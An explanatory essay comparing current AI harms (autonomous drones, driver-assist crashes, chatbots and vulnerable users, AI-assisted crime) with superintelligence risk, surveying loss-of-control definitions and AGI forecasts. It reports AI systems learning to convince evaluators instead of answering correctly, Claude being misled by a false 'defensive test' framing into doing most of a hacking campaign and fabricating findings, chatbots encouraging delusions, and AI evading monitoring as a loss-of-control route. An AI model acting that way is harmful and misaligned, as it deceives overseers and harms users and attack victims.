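# Present-day machine dangers, superintelligence risk and the analogy of alien contact

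## What is being compared, and in what terms?

Present-day machine dangers are the harms that existing automated and AI systems already cause, or could cause without any large advance in ability. Superintelligence risk is the chance that a future AI system, far more capable than any human, causes a global catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because someone misuses it. Governments, companies and charities have to divide money and skilled people between the two, and they disagree about how. Some of that disagreement is over facts and values, and some arises because people use the same words for different things.

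In one case of the first kind, on the morning of 22 August 2026, a Tesla heading south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and slid into oncoming traffic. It struck an SUV head-on and killed the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, 68. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists the car's driver-assist system as "Verified Engaged". Such a system steers and controls speed while a human driver is supposed to supervise. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact, so the filing does not show whether the software or the driver took the car off the road.

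There are no cases of the second kind, only descriptions of how things might go, because nobody has built a superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use those abilities that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. Some of the experts whose work the report reviews think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think it implausible, because they expect either that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch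 the dangerous behaviour in time.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human only at chess does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not automatically qualify either. Bengio and colleagues use that term for a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, so an AGI could match people without far exceeding them.

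In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, official use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, although the legal definitions stay the same (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). An American agency that writes about super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) gives the usual meaning as a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Only this older sense matters for the comparison with present dangers.

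Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. "Pursues" describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways the mismatch can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Or the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

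Neither experiment involved anything close to superintelligence, and neither did any damage, because people could stop the program. *From Slaves to Synths?*, a 2026 paper on law and superintelligence, separates the alignment problem (whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values) from the control problem (whether humans could contain it or switch it off). A catastrophe through loss of control requires both alignment and control to fail. Misuse is a different danger, because a superintelligence that helped someone commit mass murder would be perfectly aligned with its user.

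Loss of control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose some control to AI that falls far short of superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date"; on the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails already counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety group Apollo Research, divides loss of control into three bands. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, and would presumably include the Vineland crash if Tesla's software did cause it. In a "bounded" loss of control, the damage is severe and people can contain it only with difficulty. In a "strict" one, they cannot contain it at all, and the clearest example is extinction.

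An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* adopts his wording. The term also covers futures in which humanity survives but stays marginal indefinitely, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for. Besides extinction, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) counts lasting disempowerment and a collapse too severe for civilisation to recover from. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

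The remaining terms should be quantities. Imminence is how soon a harm is likely to occur, stated as a probability by a given date. Later events can count for or against an estimate such as "ten per cent by 2035", but "soon" is too vague to test, since two people who say it may mean dates decades apart. For a kind of harm that already occurs, the probability is close to one. For example, people will almost certainly die next year in crashes involving driver-assist, though nobody can say who or where.

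Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A hazard that is sure to kill 1,000 people has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million. Whether people should treat the two alike is a question of values, which the calculation doesn't settle. A tenfold error in the probability also produces a tenfold error in the expected loss. This matters for loss of control, because Bengio and colleagues describe its likelihood as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme.

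Tractability is the share of a problem that a given amount of extra effort would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives compared with its size. Neglected problems are often more tractable, since the people who reach a problem early can usually pick the easiest remedies. But some problems are neglected because nobody knows what to do about them.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

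Writers on AI commonly call present dangers "near-term" and superintelligence risk "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that definitions of these terms use several different criteria, sometimes within a single author's work. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by AI's capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasted "immediate or imminent challenges" with longer-term ones that are "less certain", describing the first by timing and the second by how confident we can be about them.

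Switching between the senses of "near-term" and "long-term" does little harm while advanced AI is clearly far off, because the senses then roughly agree. They diverge once someone expects superintelligence soon. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence could come soon. For anyone who agrees with Wang, losing control of a superintelligence is a near-term danger if classified by date and a long-term one if classified by the ability it requires.

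The distinction can also do social harm. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe the division among AI policy researchers as a "fuzzy split" and warn that a perceived distinction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers who believe the field has two camps may join one.

Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions in place of the two labels. *Capabilities* is how advanced the AI system is, from those in use now to much more powerful ones. *Impacts* is how far in the future the effects on society are. *Certainty* is how well people understand the issue rather than speculate about it, and *extremity* is how large the harm could be. Each dimension is a scale, and many positions lie between its ends. The dimensions are also related. Someone who looks for the largest harms usually has to accept more speculation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this trade-off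 drives much of the division between the camps.

The placements below are rough judgements, and a reader could fairly move several of them a notch.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car on driver-assist crosses a median | Existing | Immediate | High for this kind of harm, lower for the cause of any one crash | Low per crash |
| Decision-making software entrenches inequality | Existing | From now to generations ahead | Moderate for the present unfairness, low for its permanence | Moderate per person, large across a population |
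| A novice makes a biological weapon with AI help | Existing, or slightly better | Possibly within a few years | Low | Very high |

Only the crash fits the "near-term" label on every count, and even its entry in the last column needs a qualification, because every copy of the same software can have the same flaw. NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system handles glare and fog covers about 3.2 million vehicles, the news site Electrek reported in March 2026.

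The inequality example comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone, who ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have very long-lasting, even irreversible, consequences, a question that the usual labels hide. They ask the same about data-hungry applications that are changing what people regard as private. Evidence on such effects is thin, partly because they are slow. One early measurement comes from a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The figure covers only a short period and doesn't show whether the skill returns once the software is removed. Still, it shows how an ordinary system could have a lasting effect if hospitals stopped training doctors to work without it.

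The mismatch is reversed for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That is much weaker than showing that the models would help, so the risk gets a low mark for certainty. But the harm would be extreme, could come soon, and does not require superintelligence. People who dismiss extreme AI risks as science fiction tend to miss this risk, as do people who equate extreme risk with superintelligence.

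The scheme has its own weakness, because *Impacts* combines when a harm begins with how long it lasts, which Prunkl and Whittlestone list separately earlier in the paper. Entrenched inequality has already begun and may last for generations. An existential catastrophe might begin late this century or much earlier, and would by definition be permanent. Imminence, as defined above, refers only to when a harm begins.

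### Three questions that people run together

The four dimensions describe a danger but not what anyone should do about it. Deciding what to do also involves three questions that need separate answers: which danger comes first, which is worse, and which one more unit of effort, such as a million dollars or a year of a good researcher's time, would reduce the most.

Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of the confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superintelligence was imminent. Etzioni had addressed timing, but Prunkl and Whittlestone read the real dispute as being about how important and tractable the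 problem was. A *Nature* editorial made a similar move when it urged people to stop discussing tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who quotes the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people should not care about both.

Those most worried about superintelligence have their own version of the mistake. Some of them hold that the problems they work on are far more serious than any present concern. Even if they are right about which danger is worse, it does not follow that the next million dollars should go to those problems, because the money might achieve nothing.

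"Worse" can mean worse if it happens or worse in expectation. An existential catastrophe, if it happens, is almost by definition worse than any number of car crashes, but whether it is worse in expectation depends on its probability.

Which danger comes first, which is worse and where money does the most good are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that one danger kills 1,000 people every year and another has a one per cent chance of killing ten million at some point in the next twenty years. The steady danger comes first, but the other is worse, with 100,000 expected deaths over the twenty years against 20,000. If a million dollars would remove five per cent of the steady danger or a tenth of one per cent of the other, spending it on the steady danger would prevent 1,000 deaths and spending it on the other an expected 100. The money would then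 do more good against the smaller danger. If it could instead remove two per cent of the larger danger, it would prevent an expected 2,000 deaths and do more good there, although the timing and size of both dangers would be unchanged. This is why the usual formula for comparing priorities combines size, tractability and neglectedness. The best use of money can also change as spending continues, once the cheap remedies for one danger run out.

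For superintelligence, all three answers depend on guesses about how something more capable than any human would behave. Nobody has met a superior intelligence, so people reason from an imagined one, often an alien civilisation. A well-known argument from 2014 uses the question of how humanity would respond if such a civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive within a few decades.

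## What harm do dangerous machines do now, and how well can it be reduced?

People can study the dangers that machines pose today without an analogy to aliens, because they can count victims, read court filings and sometimes check whether a remedy worked. The quality of the evidence varies enormously, though. Researchers can compare the injury rate of driverless taxis with that of human drivers, but nobody can give even a rough yearly total for deaths caused by weapons that choose their own targets.

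### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. This definition comes from *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for binding rules. After someone launches the weapon, its software searches sensor data for a certain type of target, and the weapon strikes when the software finds a match. The person who launched it may not know who or what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC expects this problem to get worse with AI whose output varies from one run to the next.

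Drones already kill many civilians, but mostly with a human choosing the target. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones of all kinds caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that both armies in Ukraine use AI to help drones navigate, recognise targets and steer themselves towards them. McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years.

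On 6 July this year, Russian drones that probably chose their own final targets hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, explains how Ukrainian investigators think the drones worked. An operator programmed each drone to fly to a chosen place, such as the gas station, and it stayed on course using stored images of the terrain. Near the end, the drone picked its final target, for instance a propane tank, using software trained to recognise such tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says these are the first deaths of this kind that Ukraine has documented.

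The physical evidence is fairly strong. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone sent no radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so specialists could read what kinds of targets it was searching for. But the investigators all belong to one side of the war, and the reporters' article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, though they photographed the computers in two others.

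In November, NPR still described humans as in control "for now". The July attack contradicts that only if choosing the point of impact counts as control, since a person chose the gas station and the machine chose where to hit it. The case doesn't show that autonomy made the attack deadlier, because a piloted drone could have killed the same three people. Autonomy matters more for the number of attacks an army can mount, because drones without a radio link leave the defender no signal to jam and require fewer pilots.

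It is also hard to stop armies from getting the parts. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. Meduza reports that Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no deaths reported so far.

The main remedy governments have tried is a treaty. The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its review conference meets every five years (NPR, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026). The 2021 conference agreed only to continue discussions (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*, 2021). This September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text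 defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The next review conference, in Geneva this November, again failed to start treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites press reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding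 rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted binding rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Governments disagree about whether the existing laws of war are enough. Russia argues that they already govern autonomous technologies. Most participating governments reply that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Both can be right, because a law may apply to a weapon and still be hard to enforce. A commander has to judge whether an attack will harm civilians out of proportion to its military value, and has little basis for that judgement without being able to predict what the weapon will hit.

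The treaty is stalled despite wide support. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records an even larger majority for a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. But the United States and Russia never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might change little on the battlefield if the armies that build them do not join.

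The ICRC proposes to prohibit the most dangerous types, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, and to limit where and when armies may use the rest, and against which targets. It cites the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers as evidence that early action works, because states adopted it before the weapons were in wide use. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much. By contrast, both sides in Ukraine see autonomy as a way to win, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. The ICRC's paper describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast, which suggests that some of the opportunity for early action has passed.

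### Automated driving

Automated driving has much better numbers, but they cover two different technologies. Driver-assist, the kind of system involved in the Vineland crash, still relies on a human driver, whereas a driverless taxi has none. Good results for driverless taxis therefore don't show that driver-assist is safe.

The largest body of published evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes per million miles up to January 2025 with human crash rates from police records in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with serious injuries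 were 85% less frequent, though this estimate has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare.

Much of the dispute is about which humans to compare the cars with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving an old car without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car is a tougher standard. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, included a comparison with people in newer cars but did not separate out sober drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Against humans in recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the car explains little of the gap.

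Comparing crash rates is also difficult because driverless-car companies must report even minor collisions, while many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. Researchers can raise the human rate to allow for this, but the result then depends on the size of the adjustment. Serious crashes allow a better comparison because they seldom go unreported. Road type and weather matter too, because Waymo's early miles were mostly on city streets in places with little snow. Waymo employees wrote the larger study and helped write the other, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis. They can partly do this because the crash reports are public.

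None of this settles whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to prove they cause fewer deaths. If the death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, or farther if one occurred.

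A machine can also have a specific fault even when its average rate of harm is low. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The school district there said a first update had not ended the problem. A software recall can correct every car in a fleet at once, which no campaign aimed at human drivers can do.

Fixes for driver-assist systems have worked less well. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. By the following April the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because crashes had continued in updated cars. Warnings work only if the driver responds, and a system that drives well most of the time gives people a reason to stop paying attention.

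### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot can harm someone even when an engineer would find no fault in a short test. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can teach them to agree with the user. Agreement is harmless in most conversations but dangerous when the user is delusional or suicidal. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

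Like the families, state governments have since sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) summarises their central allegation that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. More than a dozen private suits are also under way. No court has yet tested most of these claims, and a complaint includes only the messages one side selected from what may be thousands.

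Many people at risk of suicide use chatbots, but how many have been harmed by them is unknown. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened the program. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with that many users will have many who are suicidal. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without a chatbot, and some might have fared worse.

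In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could just as easily have led to heavier use.

OpenAI has measured its safeguards mainly by what the chatbot writes. It reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. That is a substantial improvement if the test resembles real conversations, but the test doesn't measure how many deaths the change prevented. The company also introduced parental controls in September 2025, which help only if a parent sets them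 up and the teenager uses the linked account.

### Crime and influence campaigns

AI mostly helps criminals do familiar things faster and more cheaply. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports that 54% of people who received an AI-written email tailored to them clicked its link. Emails by human experts did equally well, and generic ones got 12%. Doing without the experts' labour matters most to a criminal who wants to target thousands of people individually. The study had only 101 participants, and it measured clicks rather than thefts.

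AI can also do much of the hacking itself. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Anthropic's Claude model that it was carrying out a defensive security test. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though it made up some of its findings, including passwords that did not work. The group attacked about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims, but a well-funded group banned by one company can move to another company's model.

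Nobody has a good total for this kind of harm. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime of all kinds in 2024, but AI's contribution is unknown. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are. They also leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because a program that finds software flaws can help people exploit or repair them.

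Influence campaigns try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI said on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts belonging to two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes how both combined AI with older methods. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently with local staff who did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those journalists' names.

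The campaigns' reach was limited but not negligible. The Iranian group's AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention, while some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. In both cases, the more successful part depended more on a trusted intermediary, such as a research centre or news outlet, than on the volume of text AI could produce. Neither the articles nor the denials show that anyone changed their mind. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can persuade people as well as human writing does in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. OpenAI's account covers only the campaigns it detected on its own service.

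### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects AI incidents mainly from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI may have become more harmful, but people were also using it much more and journalists were writing about it more. The count can't separate these causes, because the database doesn't record how much AI was used, such as in miles driven or conversations held. The count also gives every incident the same weight, whether it involves a rude chatbot or a fatal crash.

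Reporting also differs between dangers. A car with a constant data connection can notify its maker of a crash within minutes, so companies with connected fleets tend to report more crashes than others. For this reason, NHTSA warns against using its raw totals to rank manufacturers. A fraud victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could identify the drones as autonomous partly because some failed to explode. If all of them had exploded, the three deaths might have been recorded as ordinary drone deaths. Incident counts are therefore good evidence that a type of harm occurs, but not of how common it is or whether it is growing.

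### Whether a present danger is a tractable one

Driverless taxis give some support to an assumption often made by people who want to prioritise present dangers, that a harm we can already observe is one we can reduce. A regulator can order a recall, a company can change its whole fleet, and the next million miles will show whether the change worked. The company also has a commercial reason to want fewer crashes. But the large reductions that Waymo reports are relative to human drivers. They show that replacing human drivers could prevent many injuries, but not how much a given sum of money would reduce the harm that the machines still do.

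The weapons talks lack nearly all of these advantages. The governments that would have to accept limits expect to gain from the weapons and can veto the rules, and armies seldom publish their failures. More than ten years of discussion in Geneva have produced a draft text but no binding rule. This record is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable, since a modest push might still turn the 2028 draft into a treaty. But agreement has become harder because autonomous weapons are already in use, and armies that rely on a weapon have more to lose by giving it up.

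Chatbots and crime fall in between. OpenAI can retrain a model that hundreds of millions of people use, which could have a large effect, but nobody has shown how many deaths better answers prevent. The effects of remedies for crime are measured just as poorly, and criminals adapt to each remedy.

| Danger | People harmed | Remedies tried | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Three documented civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026; total unknown | UN talks; limits on chip sales | No binding rules; chips still reach Russia by resale |
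| Automated driving | Known crash by crash; too few driverless miles in the published studies to compare deaths | Recalls, software updates, crash reporting | Driverless taxis: 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans. Driver-assist: crashes continued after Tesla's recall |
| Chatbots and vulnerable users | About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning in 2025; number harmed by the chatbot unknown | Retraining, parental controls, lawsuits | Bad answers in OpenAI's hardest self-harm tests fell from 23% to 9%; effect on deaths unknown |
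| AI-assisted crime and influence | No reliable total; about thirty organisations attacked in one campaign | Account bans, warnings to victims | Some operations lost access to one company's service; effect on overall crime unknown |

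## How near is superintelligence, and how likely is it to end in catastrophe?

Superintelligence has no record of harm to count, as there is for crashes and lawsuits, so estimates of its risk have to come from forecasts. The overall risk is the chance that superintelligence arrives by a given date multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Two people may therefore both put the risk at 10% this century for different reasons. The first may think arrival is certain and the chance of catastrophe after that is 10%, while the second may think arrival has a 20% chance and catastrophe after that a 50% chance. If a new AI model then broke every performance record, the second person would have to raise the estimate sharply, while the first, who already expected arrival, might not change it at all.

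### When it might arrive

Most surveys ask when AI will match people, not when it will far exceed them, so their dates are best read as the earliest that superintelligence might arrive. One of the most detailed is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

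*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's latest answers on AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

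The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their date for a 50% chance, if it happens, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by the 80% chance that it happens gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

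Other groups expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, about 2,000 users of the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard on the EA Forum. Respondents to the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Both groups chose to take part, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon are probably more likely to do so.

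The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published on AI when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

| Group and year | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 (AI Impacts) | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
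| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Self-selected forecasters, 2025 (AI Futures Project) | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 (*Situational Awareness*) | AGI | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

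The two 2023 answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the researchers' date for full automation of occupations was 69 years later than their date for tasks. They also gave AI a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s but, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes, only a 5% chance of doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. A respondent's date therefore depends heavily on what the question brings to mind, and a ten-year gap between two surveys may come from wording alone.

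A fall within one survey that keeps the same question, such as the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023, is better evidence. LEAP also asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, a modest shift in the same direction.

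Short-term forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. This spring, the median forecast from LEAP's experts was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

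Predicting test scores well doesn't make someone right about AGI, though. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Even the best-known believers in short timelines are very unsure when superintelligence will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, has given a range from 2027 to 2195, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later.

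### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without this feature have gained only 6 points a year. The first reasoning model scored about 137, so a steady rise of 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 167 this November. Globaia reports from Epoch's data that the actual record is 174.

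No score on the index corresponds to AGI or superintelligence, so nobody can use its trend to predict when either will arrive. Progress is also uneven. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

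The forecasts depend most on AI's ability to do AI research, because each system could help build a better one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this loop could produce an "intelligence explosion", with superintelligence following soon after AGI. Some of the most direct evidence on the loop comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

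That is fast for seven months, but OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Research consists of many such steps. If an agent has a 46% chance of success at each step and failures are independent, it will get through five in a row without help only about 2% of the time, so people are still doing an essential part of the work. At a 79% success rate, the chance of completing all five would rise to 31%.

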